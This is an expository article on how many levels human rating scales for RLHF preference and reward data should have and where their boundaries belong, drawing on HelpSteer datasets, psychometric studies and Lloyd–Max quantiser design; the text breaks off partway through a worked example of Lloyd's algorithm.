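# How many levels a human rating scale should have, and where to put them, when collecting preference and reward data

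## What happens when a judgement becomes a level on a scale?

A rating scale is a short, fixed list of answers that people use to report how good something is. Film critics and hotel guests use rating scales, and so do the people AI companies pay to judge the output of language models. Developers use the paid raters' judgements to train a *reward model*, which takes a response and returns a score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

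A rater can notice differences that are too small for the scale to record. They may find one response a little worse than the one before it and still have to give both "4 out of 5". Engineers call a rule that does this kind of rounding a *quantiser*. It maps a continuous value to one of a few levels, as a digital recorder does with the voltage from a microphone. The theory of how to design quantisers is old and well developed, but it is harder to apply to people than to recorders, because the rule is in the rater's head, differs from one rater to the next, and rounds a value that was already noisy.

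### One response on a five-level scale

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The response describes a method that works but never mentions that hot water shrinks wool. The response has some *true quality*, the unobserved value on a continuous line that a rating should measure. This assumes that a single such value exists, which is contestable. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF, Lambert objects that preferences have many dimensions, which a reward model reduces to one number, and that they drift during and after labelling. The assumption is still the natural place to start, because every scale with a "better" end and a "worse" end relies on it.

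Let the average response have a quality of 0, and let one unit be the standard deviation of true quality in the batch. In this worked example, the wine response has a true quality of 0.6. A rater reads it and forms an impression of its quality. This *perceived quality* is the true quality plus the error of one rater on one occasion. The error includes anything specific to that reading, such as the rater being in a hurry or having ruined a jumper last winter. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 0.75 and this rater's error is −0.7. The perceived quality is then −0.1.

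The occasion on which someone makes a judgement matters, because people also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether assistants should use what they remember about a user, includes a small test of this. Ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

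Next the rater has to choose a level. In *HelpSteer2*, a public dataset from Nvidia (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored helpfulness from 0 to 4, with a sentence explaining each level. The wine response could be a 3 ("mostly helpful") or a 2 ("partially helpful"). The point on the line of perceived quality where this rater switches from one to the other is a *boundary*. Five levels need four boundaries. Suppose they lie at −1.5, −1.0, 0 and 1.2. An impression of −0.1 falls just below the third boundary, so the rater reports 2, although a rater without error would have reported 3.

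In the last step, training code turns the reported level into a number, its *coded value*. In HelpSteer2 this was the printed digit itself. Wang and colleagues trained their reward model to predict a score between 0 and 4 and penalised the squared error. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes human feedback, in general terms, as a measurement that someone must translate into a form that can update a reward model. For the wine response, the translation has turned 0.6 on one line into 2.0 on another.

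### What the printed numbers leave open

Different people decide the number of levels, the position of the boundaries and the coded values. The designer sets the number of levels. The raters decide where the boundaries fall, and the designer can only influence this through the wording of the levels, examples and training. Whoever writes the training code picks the coded values, and can change them years later without consulting the raters.

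A row of digits hides all this, because 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 looks like a ruler. Here is the worked example in full, with normal distributions for true quality and error:

| Level and HelpSteer2 wording | Range of perceived quality | Chance that the wine response gets it | Average true quality of all responses at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "not useful or helpful at all" | below −1.5 | 0.3% | −1.35 |
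| 1, "borderline unhelpful" | −1.5 to −1.0 | 1.4% | −0.79 |
| 2, "partially helpful" | −1.0 to 0 | 19.5% | −0.30 |
| 3, "mostly helpful" | 0 to 1.2 | 57.6% | 0.36 |
| 4, "extremely helpful" | above 1.2 | 21.2% | 1.19 |

Level 1 covers half a unit of perceived quality, level 3 covers more than twice that, and the end levels have no outer limit. The final column gives one sensible set of coded values, and its steps are also uneven. Going from 1 to 2 is worth 0.49 units of true quality, while going from 3 to 4 is worth 0.84. A reward model trained on the printed digits learns that these two steps are the same size. This may do little harm in practice, but treating the steps as equal is still a decision, and spacing the digits evenly on a screen doesn't make it correct.

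The arbitrariness is easier to see in scales for comparing two responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) offered six graded answers from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and numbered them −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The numbering skips 0, so the step from −1 to 1 is twice as large as the others. A seventh answer, "Neither response is valid", was numbered −100, which is clearly a label rather than a quantity. The team then averaged the three closest answers for each pair and rounded the result. This put 22% of pairs at 0, which no rater could have chosen, and the team left those pairs out of training.

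The wording of the levels may not fix the boundaries between them either. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same six graded answers on more than 40,000 pairs. For general, scientific and coding questions, the answers cluster around "better" in both directions, with a dip in the middle. For questions in languages other than English, they cluster around the middle. Wang and colleagues guess that the contractor for the first group, Scale AI, may have trained its raters to give firm answers, while another contractor, Translated, supplied the raters for the rest. Their other guess is that the multilingual questions, which came from an older collection called ShareGPT, were easier, so the responses differed less. Neither guess fits all the data. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, where the answers cluster in the middle, and the coding questions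 also came from ShareGPT, yet show the dip. Label counts alone can't show whether the boundaries shifted or the responses themselves differed.

### Reliability

How much of a rater's impression is about the response, and how much is about the rater and the day? *Reliability* is the share of the variance in one rater's perceived quality that comes from true quality:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

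In the example, true quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.75², or 0.5625, so reliability is 1 / 1.5625 = 0.64. If two raters make independent errors of this size, their impressions of the same responses correlate at 0.64. Averaging the impressions of three such raters cuts the error variance to a third and raises reliability to 0.84.

Reliability depends on both the raters and the responses they rate. If the same raters, working just as carefully, judge a batch of more similar responses, with a true-quality variance of 0.5 instead of 1, reliability falls to 0.47.

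Published datasets rarely include this ratio. They usually come with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters' reported levels agree beyond what chance would produce. The usual version for graded answers weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as heavily as a 0 against a 1. This weighting again assumes that the levels are equally spaced. Kappa also depends on which data the team removed before computing it. In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness was 0.465 in the first round. It rose to 0.706 after Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and kept only the three closest ratings per response, and to 0.791 after they dropped responses on which raters still differed by more than two levels. Some of that gain must be real improvement, but some comes from selection, because the three closest of five ratings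 will agree well however noisy the raters are. The published figures don't separate the two.

### Rating one response, or comparing two

The steps so far describe a *pointwise rating*, in which the rater sees one response and gives it a level. The alternative is a *graded comparison*, in which the rater sees two responses to the same request and says which is better and by how much. The steps are the same, except that the rater now perceives a difference between the responses and compares it with the boundaries between levels of difference.

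Suppose a second response to the wine question does warn against hot water and has a true quality of 0.9. Even a rater who made no errors would give both responses a 3, so the ratings would not reflect the warning. Comparing the two side by side, the same rater could report that the second is "slightly better". A comparison also cancels whatever the rater applies to both responses equally, such as general severity.

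The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a reward *r* and makes the probability that a rater prefers A to B a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Equivalently, the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that A wins (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*). Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Because the predictions depend only on reward differences, adding 10 to the reward of every response to the wine question changes none of them. Rewards for different questions therefore can't be compared directly. The basic formula also doesn't distinguish "slightly" better from "much"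 better, so developers who want to use the strength of a preference have to extend it.

Comparisons can pick up differences that ratings miss. HelpSteer2-Preference contains both ratings and comparisons for the same responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Overall, the correlation between the preference and the difference in scores was 0.90. But raters scored both responses and then compared them in the same sitting, which probably raised the correlation, since someone who has just scored one response 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to prefer the second.

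Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and direct choices for 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others picked the better response in each pair or answered "equal", with four workers on every item. When the researchers converted the ratings into choices (a 5 beats a 4), these matched the direct choices in only 40.6% of pairs. When the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks on 42,000 pairs, its ratings and choices matched in 42%.

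Human ratings and comparisons disagreed on 60% of pairs, but in about three quarters of these mismatches one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners in 14% of all pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. Ties were more common in the ratings (41%) than in the comparisons (31%), as one would expect if close responses land on the same level.

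People also disagree with each other when they do the same task. Bansal and colleagues measured how well a fourth worker's choice matched the majority of the other three, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. With the same half credit, their table of ratings against comparisons gives about 63%. The match is rough because the two calculations may pool workers slightly differently, but it suggests that a good part of the inconsistency between ratings and comparisons would have appeared between two groups doing the identical task.

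The format probably still has some effect. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with those from an OpenAI model, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the rating-trained one raised it only to 39.2%. When people rated the responses instead, the rating-trained model did better, but by less than a percentage point, which is too small a difference to rely on. The explanation for the inconsistency is even less reliable. According to the abstract, people give dense responses higher ratings but favor accuracy when they compare, yet in the example the paper discusses, people preferred the dense response when comparing and scored it lower when rating.

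### The scales that developers have used

The wording and number of levels vary more than one might expect, given how few public datasets exist. Only the first two rows of the table below are recent, and the others are historical. *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) are Meta's reports on two generations of its language models. Anthropic's early comparison data and OpenAI's InstructGPT, both from 2022, were among the first large uses of RLHF on general-purpose assistants.

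| Data | Judgement | Levels | Tie allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | graded comparison | "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better", "B much better" | yes |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | graded comparison | "much better", "better", "slightly better", in each direction; also "Neither response is valid" | no |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | graded comparison | the same as HelpSteer3-Preference | no |
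| HelpSteer2, 2024 | pointwise, on five attributes | 0 to 4; for helpfulness, "not useful or helpful at all" up to "extremely helpful" | two responses can share a level |
| Llama 3, 2024 | choice plus strength | four strengths, from "significantly better" to "marginally better" | no |
| Llama 2, 2023 | choice plus strength | "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", "negligibly better / unsure" | no, though "unsure" comes close |
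| Anthropic's early data, 2022 | graded comparison | eight points from A to B, as Lambert describes them | no |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | ranking | an order of responses, according to Shen and colleagues | not stated there |

Meta's four strengths give as many levels as Anthropic's eight-point scale, because the rater first picks one of the two responses and then chooses among four strengths for it, which makes eight possible ratings.

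Developers disagree mainly about whether to let raters choose a tie. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues left it out to make raters choose a side and look harder at small differences. Every valid pair then gets a direction, meaning which response is better, but for close pairs the direction may be mostly error. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* hints at this even on a scale with a tie. People kept to the same side in 34 of 46 cases after "much better" and in 17 of 29 after "slightly better". The gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so it could be due to chance, and a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as not keeping to the same side. The researchers nevertheless kept only the "much better" pairs for their reward model. Meta similarly trained on only the top two strengths for Llama 3. According to the textbook *Reinforcement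 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers keep every direction and drop the strength, so "much better" and "slightly better" reach the reward model as the same label.

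## How many levels can people use reliably?

Most scales developers have used to collect preferences have five to eight levels. A popular argument for this range is that people can distinguish only about seven things. The argument began with experiments on tones and salt water, and psychologists have tested it on questionnaires for decades without settling it.

One reason is that the studies have measured different things. Some have looked at *agreement*, or how closely different raters' answers match. Others have looked at *reliability*, often by asking the same questions twice or by checking whether answers to related questions correlate. *Validity*, or whether the answers track what they are supposed to measure, is harder to establish because checking it takes evidence from outside the ratings. The time each rating takes also matters, because it affects how many ratings a budget will buy.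 Adding levels can improve one of these and make another worse.

### Where the number seven comes from

Symonds proposed seven levels in 1924 because he thought they gave the best reliability between raters, as Preston and Colman (2000) recount in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*. The psychologist George Miller gave the famous explanation for the number in 1956, arguing that people can distinguish about seven magnitudes, plus or minus two, when they judge along a single dimension.

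Miller's evidence came from experiments on *absolute judgement*, in which people identify one stimulus at a time with nothing to compare it to. A pointwise rating has the same structure. In one experiment, listeners had to say which tone from a known set they were hearing. They made no mistakes with two or three tones but often did with five or more. The information in their answers is measured in bits. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities, two bits among four, and three among eight. Even with 14 tones, the listeners' answers conveyed only about 2.5 bits, the same as if they had identified six tones perfectly.

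In Garner's experiment, people distinguished about five levels of loudness (2.3 bits). They distinguished about four levels of saltiness (1.9 bits) and did better at reading the position of a pointer between two marks, with roughly ten to fifteen positions (3.2 to 3.9 bits). The average across all the judgements Miller had figures for was 2.6 bits.

In one version of one of the pointer experiments, observers could answer with any number from 0 to 100. In the other, they could use only the positions that actually occurred. The answers conveyed about 3.25 bits in both versions, so allowing the extra numbers neither increased nor reduced the information.

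These results don't translate directly into a rule for rating text, because the tones differed in only one respect. When listeners judged six features of a sound and gave a separate answer for each, they conveyed 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 different sounds. A response about wine stains can be accurate, incomplete and too long, but a rater who gives one overall score has to combine these judgments instead of reporting each separately. Having more features gives the rater more to notice, but people also weigh the features differently, which is hardly an issue with pitch.

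Text is also much harder to judge than tones. If true quality and rater error both have normal distributions, the information that one impression carries about true quality is

$$\text{bits} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{1}{1-\text{reliability}}$$

The rater of the wine response had a reliability of 0.64, which gives 0.74 bits, less than the one bit needed to settle a yes-or-no question. To match the 2.5 bits of the pitch experiment, the rater would need a reliability of about 0.97. It would be bad advice to give this rater two levels at most, as the argument from capacity implies if taken literally, because capacity measures only the distinctions that someone can make without error. A noisy impression can still be worth recording on a fine scale, especially if someone will average it with others.

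In 1960 Garner tested seven rating scales with between 4 and 20 levels and found that ratings discriminated better as the number of levels rose, according to Yang, Sung and Chou (2026) in *How continuous is continuous enough?* He concluded that no single number was best. Preston and Colman cite him for the view that scales with more than 20 levels give the most information, and contrast it with a 1970 study in which Green and Rao found little to gain beyond six or seven.

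### What questionnaires show

Most of the evidence on the number of levels comes from questionnaire research, where reliability usually describes a person's total score over several questions rather than one rater's judgment of one response.

Preston and Colman asked 149 people, mostly undergraduates at Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Everyone answered the same five questions, about matters such as the promptness of service, on each of eleven scales in random order. Ten of the scales had from 2 to 11 levels, and on the other, people wrote a number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated all the ratings. The table gives the results for eight of the scales.

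| Levels | Correlation between first and second test | Consistency across the five questions (Cronbach's alpha) | Correlation with an overall rating | "Quick to use", out of 100 | Lets me "express my feelings", out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 87 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 84 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 82 | 73 |
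| 10 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 83 | 76 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 78 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 71 | 79 |

Preston and Colman found that scales with two to four levels had significantly lower test-retest reliability than several longer ones, and that the 101-level scale had significantly lower test-retest reliability than those with eight and nine. The five-level scale did not differ significantly from any other. No two scales differed significantly in alpha or in correlation with the overall rating. These results don't fully support their recommendation of 7, 9 or 10 levels, or their doubt that the popularity of five is justified.

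The fall at 101 levels may not be due to the number of levels, since people wrote their answers on that scale but circled them on the others. The correlation with the overall rating is a weak test of validity because the same person gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, and it can't show that the service was good. The speed figures are respondents' opinions of how quick each scale felt, as no one timed them.

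Simms and colleagues made a similar comparison with personality questionnaires in 2019. According to Yang and colleagues, reliability rose up to seven levels and did not improve after that, even with a continuous scale. Kutscher and Eid (2024), in *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, cite the same experiment as support for four and six levels. Both readings could be right if the gains between four and seven levels were small.

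Yang and colleagues recently combined simulations with a large test in schools. Each simulated person had a position on a trait and answered each question at a point on a continuous line, with random scatter. The researchers then divided the line into 3 to 20 levels of equal width and measured how much reliability was lost.

In the school test, 3,434 Taiwanese students with an average age of 13.7 answered 60 questions about career interests, ten for each of six types. The test compared ten formats, ranging from five levels to 101 levels and a continuous line. Each class used two or three formats, and neighbouring groups shared one so that the researchers could link the results. The student figures below are averages of the published reliabilities for the six types of interest.

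| Levels | Simulation, 11 questions, 200 people | Students, 10 questions per interest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.810 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.840 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.848 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.851 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 0.853 | 0.83 |
| 13 | 0.853 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.855 | 0.83 |
| 101 | not tested | 0.87 |
| continuous | 0.856 | 0.88 |

Yang and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the students' results between five and twenty levels to find the point of diminishing returns. The lines met at 7.6 levels, with a standard error of 0.3. This estimate is indirect because no student used a scale with six or eight levels. The bend is roughly where the steep line from five to seven levels would reach the plateau if extended. A safer conclusion is that the students gained a lot between five and seven levels, less between seven and nine, and nothing consistent between nine and twenty.

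The two columns also differ in how much reliability finer scales add, and this difference matters more than the bend. Going from five to seven levels added 0.008 to reliability in the simulation and 0.08 among the students, ten times as much. Going from 20 levels to a continuous line added 0.001 in the simulation and about 0.05 among the students. The simulated formats differ only in how coarsely they round, so that kind of rounding can't explain most of the gains among the students.

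Several other explanations are possible. Students may have mostly used two or three levels of the shorter scales, which would make those scales coarser in practice than they look. Students also answered the same questions more than once in a session, which may have helped them answer consistently. The classes with the finest scales may have differed from the others, although the shared formats limit how much this could matter. Finer scales may also leave more room for personal habits, such as always putting the marker in the same spot, which the analysis would count as reliability.

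### Why two kinds of analysis disagree

Yang and colleagues blame the conflict with earlier studies partly on method. Most of the older work used *classical test theory*, in which researchers estimate reliability from correlations, either between questions or between occasions. *Item response theory* starts from a model of how a person with a given position on the trait answers each question. Fitting the model yields an estimate of everyone's position, with a standard error, and then

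$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of the estimates} - \text{mean squared standard error}}{\text{variance of the estimates}}$$

According to Yang and colleagues, classical methods tend to give lower figures for the same data. They add that most item-response models only accept separate levels, so researchers who tested continuous scales often grouped the answers into bins before analysing them. Simms and colleagues did this with answers on a 1,000-point line. Binning loses some of the detail being compared, while a model for continuous answers keeps it.

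This is a fair criticism of some earlier work, but it doesn't explain the decline Preston and Colman found at 101 levels. Their scale used whole numbers from 0 to 100, so they didn't need to bin the responses. A method that lowers all the figures also wouldn't turn a rise into a fall, unless it lowered them more for long scales than for short ones.

A more likely explanation is that the two methods count different errors. Suppose someone rates a restaurant's service 83 today and 76 in two weeks. A retest counts that difference as error. A single-session analysis can't detect it, because it has only one answer to each question and can only measure how well answers to related questions fit together. The table from Leicester supports this explanation, since alpha, which also uses a single session, stayed at 0.85 with 101 levels while the retest correlation dropped. The retest is more relevant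 to annotation, because a difference that a rater can't reproduce a week later is not much use to a reward model, even if it fits the rater's other answers that day.

### Personal habits that look like precision

Some people favour the ends of a scale, some avoid them, and some stay within a favourite range. Psychologists call this habit *response style*. It complicates the case for finer scales, because a person's habit can be very consistent without reflecting the trait being measured.

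In *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, Kutscher, Crayen and Eid (2017) looked for such habits among 7,036 Australian employees who had rated five aspects of their jobs from 0 to 10. Their model groups people by how they use the scale. For each group, it estimates the point at which each pair of neighbouring levels is equally likely. If people use the scale as intended, these points come in the same order as the levels. If two of them are reversed, the level in between is never the most likely answer, and the researchers take this as a sign that people avoid it.

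None of the three groups used all eleven levels properly. The largest, with 40% of the employees, distinguished at most six. The other two distinguished fewer and tended to choose levels near the ends. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that a scale of two to six levels without a midpoint might suit job satisfaction better. However, the test is strict, because a level that is never the most likely answer may still carry some information when people choose it.

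They also cite earlier estimates that misuse of the scale accounts for up to a quarter of the variability in scores, and warn that it can artificially raise reliability. For example, suppose each answer on an eight-question survey is the sum of the trait, a habit of answering high or low, and random error that is independent for each answer, with variances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Averaging the eight answers cuts the error variance to 0.05 but leaves the habit's variance at 0.1, so the variance of the average is 0.65. A measure of consistency such as alpha would be 0.60 / 0.65, or 0.92, but the trait's share of the variance is only 0.50 / 0.65, or 0.77. Without the habit, both figures would be 0.91. If adding levels to the scale increases the habit's effect on answers, the published reliability can therefore improve while the measurement gets worse.

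Kutscher and Eid tried to separate the two. They gave 7,042 crowd workers eight questions about *flourishing*, an aspect of psychological well-being, on a scale of 4, 6 or 11 levels assigned at random. The workers then picked whichever of the three scales they preferred and answered again. After the researchers had corrected for response style, reliability looked like this:

| Levels | Assigned scale | Self-chosen scale |
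|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Without the correction, every scale scored at least 0.90 on a standard measure of consistency. The different formulas may explain some of that gap, but the gap fits the objection that habits make questionnaires look more precise than they are.

The column for self-chosen scales shows the larger rise, from 0.64 to 0.82, but it is weaker evidence on the number of levels. People who choose an 11-level scale may be people who make finer distinctions, and everyone had already answered the questions once. The assigned scales come closer to a fair test, and there the gain from 4 to 11 levels was only 0.05. Choice does seem to have helped people use the scale in an orderly way, since 55% to 58% did so on a scale they chose, compared with 40% to 46% on an assigned one. Even the orderly users of the self-chosen 11-level scale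 told apart about seven levels on average.

In the same experiment, the correlation between flourishing and self-esteem on the assigned scales fell from 0.50 with four levels to 0.45 with six and 0.41 with eleven. The correlation with people's belief in their own abilities fell from 0.41 to 0.33. These drops are a small warning about validity, because more reliable scores should correlate more strongly with related traits. Correlations with other traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, barely changed. The higher figures may have been the misleading ones, because people can bring the same answering habits to both questionnaires. Either way, a rise in reliability is weak evidence that a scale has become better at measuring what it should.

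### From describing oneself to judging a response

A questionnaire usually measures one thing with many questions, while an annotator often gives only one answer about a response. Extra levels add less when many answers are summed, because the total is fine-grained even if each answer is coarse. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, a 61-question test had a reliability of 0.967 with three levels and 0.977 with continuous answers. Extra levels helped more on shorter tests.

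The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates a test's reliability to its length, can estimate the reliability of a single answer if all questions are assumed to be equally good. Applied to the 11-question reliabilities in the simulation, it gives 0.28 per answer with three levels, 0.34 with seven and 0.35 with a continuous line. Having enough levels therefore matters more for annotation than for questionnaires, but going beyond seven still adds little in this simulation. Working out how the gain varies with a rater's noise requires a separate calculation.

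*Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* (Gries, Berry and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 186 publications on how patients report their health. In medicine, questionnaires with many questions commonly use five or seven worded levels, while single questions, for instance about pain, commonly use eleven numbers or a continuous line. Developers rarely document why they chose a scale, so this convention isn't strong evidence for how many levels to use. No type of scale was consistently best across the studies reviewed, although five or six worded levels distinguished patients better than fewer did.

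Response style also works differently in annotation. In a questionnaire, the person with the habit is also the person being measured, so the habit ends up in the score. When several people rate the same response, one rater's habit of severity lowers their agreement instead of inflating it. It can still inflate a rater's agreement with their own earlier ratings, since they will be severe both times. And if a severe rater handles most of one language model's output, that model will look worse than it is.

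The extra time needed to use a scale with more levels probably matters less for annotators than for survey respondents. A respondent can answer a question about a restaurant in a few seconds, so a slower scale noticeably lengthens the task. A rater who has just spent several minutes checking code will hardly notice the extra moment it takes to choose among nine levels instead of five. However, the extra levels may frustrate raters who can't see the difference between a 6 and a 7.

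Some older psychology studies are closer to annotation because they concern several people rating the same thing. According to Preston and Colman's summary, Bendig found in the 1950s that reliability between raters was about the same with three, five, seven and nine levels, and lower with eleven. In a 1985 simulation by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, reliability rose up to seven levels, with only trivial gains from there to 100. Hancock and Klockars (1991), the only study in the summary that compared ratings with an objective measure of the things rated, found that ratings on nine levels tracked the measure better than ratings on five.

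### When people rate text

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fine or continuous scales tended to make raters of generated language more consistent than coarse or binary ones. The paper's own experiment seems to favor a coarser scale. It compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and people and language models agreed most closely on 0–5.

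Twelve graduate students scored 150 items on all three scales, in random order. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, covering sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, truthful answers, summaries and open-ended questions to an assistant. Six language models scored the same items. Li and colleagues measured agreement with an *intraclass correlation*, which reaches 1 only if both sides give the same scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one side consistently gives higher scores. In the table below, the column for a single student is calculated from the panel's figure.

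| Scale | Reliability of the 12 students' average | Reliability of a single student | Agreement between the students' average and the models' average | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the range of numbers, not the number of levels. To isolate that effect, they let both the students and the models use fractions on every scale, so a student could answer 3.7 out of 5. The results also didn't steadily improve or worsen as the scale got longer, since the longest scale did almost as well as the shortest and the middle one did worst.

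Much of the weak result for 0–10 also comes from the six men among the students. The reliability of their group's average dropped from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while the six women's was almost the same on both scales (0.933 and 0.932). Agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751 for the men, but only from 0.831 to 0.805 for the women. In a group of six, one or two people who used the 0–10 scale in an unusual way could produce a drop like the men's, so these results don't show that 0–10 is a bad scale, let alone that men and women need different ones.

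The ranking also changes with the material. The 0–5 scale came first on four of the six benchmarks, but 0–100 did best on sentence similarity and 0–10 did best on the open-ended questions, which most resemble what RLHF raters see. On those questions, agreement was 0.570 for 0–10, 0.517 for 0–5 and 0.470 for 0–100. These differences could easily be chance, because each benchmark had only 25 items. By the usual approximation for correlations, an estimate of 0.517 from that many items is compatible with anything from about 0.15 to 0.76.

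Li and colleagues also varied the randomness of two of the six models, Llama and Gemini. The 0–5 scale came first or tied for first in six of the eight combinations of model and setting, so randomness in the models' answers is unlikely to have produced the result. The students and items were the same each time, however, so this check doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the human ratings. The six models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer among the strongest, and newer ones may respond to the scale differently.

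Agreement with a language model also does not show that the ratings are valid. Language models that act as judges tend to favour long and elaborate answers, and if the students did too, the two would agree because they shared a bias. The models' own scores on the three scales were less consistent for the open-ended questions, where the intraclass correlation averaged 0.74, than for toxic language, where it was about 0.95.

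The students' reliability on the open-ended questions may be more useful to someone designing an annotation project than the ranking of the scales. On the 0–5 scale, the average of all twelve students' ratings had a reliability of 0.899, which implies about 0.43 for a single student. Averaging three students would raise that to 0.69, while the largest difference between scales for a single student was 0.08 across the whole comparison.

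## Where would Lloyd–Max design put the boundaries?

Some placements of the four boundaries on a five-level scale lose much more detail than others. If three of the boundaries separate degrees of failure, for example, all the good responses end up on the top two levels. Engineers developed *Lloyd–Max design* to solve the same problem when they began to transmit speech as digits. Given the distribution of a quantity and the number of levels, it finds the boundaries and coded values that minimize the mean squared error.

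### The two conditions

Let *x* be perceived quality, let *f(x)* be its probability density, and let the scale have *L* levels. Level *k* runs from boundary *b*ₖ₋₁ to boundary *b*ₖ and has the coded value *c*ₖ. The lowest and highest levels have no outer limit. The mean squared error is

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{L}\int_{b_{k-1}}^{b_k}(x-c_k)^2 f(x)\,dx$$

The *distortion* is *D* divided by the variance of *x*. From here on, one unit is the standard deviation of perceived quality unless stated otherwise, so the variance is 1 and the distortion equals *D*.

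Suppose first that the boundaries can't move. Setting the derivative of *D* with respect to *c*ₖ to zero gives

$$c_k = \frac{\int_{b_{k-1}}^{b_k} x f(x)\,dx}{\int_{b_{k-1}}^{b_k} f(x)\,dx}$$

This is the average perceived quality of the responses at that level. Lloyd (1982), in *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*, explains the result by analogy with mechanics. If we treat probability as mass spread along a line, each integral in *D* is a moment of inertia, which is smallest around the centre of mass.

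Now suppose that the coded values can't move. The error for a response depends only on how far it lies from the coded value it gets, so every response should get the nearest one. Each boundary must therefore lie midway between its neighbours:

$$b_k = \frac{c_k + c_{k+1}}{2}$$

The best design has to meet both conditions. When the coded values are interval means, *D* also equals the variance of *x* minus the variance of the coded values, so a good quantiser preserves as much of the variance of *x* as possible. This form also makes *D* easy to calculate by hand.

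Several people worked on this problem independently. According to Bock (2008), in *Origins and extensions of the k-means algorithm in cluster analysis*, Dalenius posed it in 1950 as the problem of dividing a population into groups for sampling, and he already used the midpoint condition. Lloyd wrote his paper at Bell Laboratories in 1957, and it circulated there as a draft. He didn't submit it to a journal, mainly because the numerical tables were incomplete, and it was published only in 1982. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, derived the same conditions and published tables for the normal distribution with up to 36 levels. Cox (1957) approached the problem from statistics, asking how to condense observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and made numerical recommendations for normally distributed data.

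### One round of the algorithm by hand

The boundaries depend on the coded values and the coded values depend on the boundaries, so neither condition gives the answer by itself. Lloyd's algorithm alternates between them:

1. Choose trial boundaries.
2. Set each coded value to the mean of its interval.
3. Move each boundary to the midpoint between neighbouring coded values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the changes are negligible.

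Neither step can increase the error. Statisticians know the same procedure as *k-means clustering*, which also works in more than one dimension.

Take a standard normal distribution and five levels, with trial boundaries at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The mean of the interval from *a* to *b* is

$$\frac{\varphi(a)-\varphi(b)}{\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)}$$

where φ is the normal density and Φ is the share of the distribution below a point. By symmetry, the middle coded value is 0, and the left half mirrors the right. From 0.5 to 1.5, the mean is (0.3521 − 0.1295) / (0.9332 − 0.6915), or 0.921. Above 1.5, it is 0.1295 / 0.0668, or 1.939. The new boundaries on the right are halfway between 0 and 0.921, at 0.460, and halfway between 0.921 and 1.939, at 1.430. Repeating the calculation gives:

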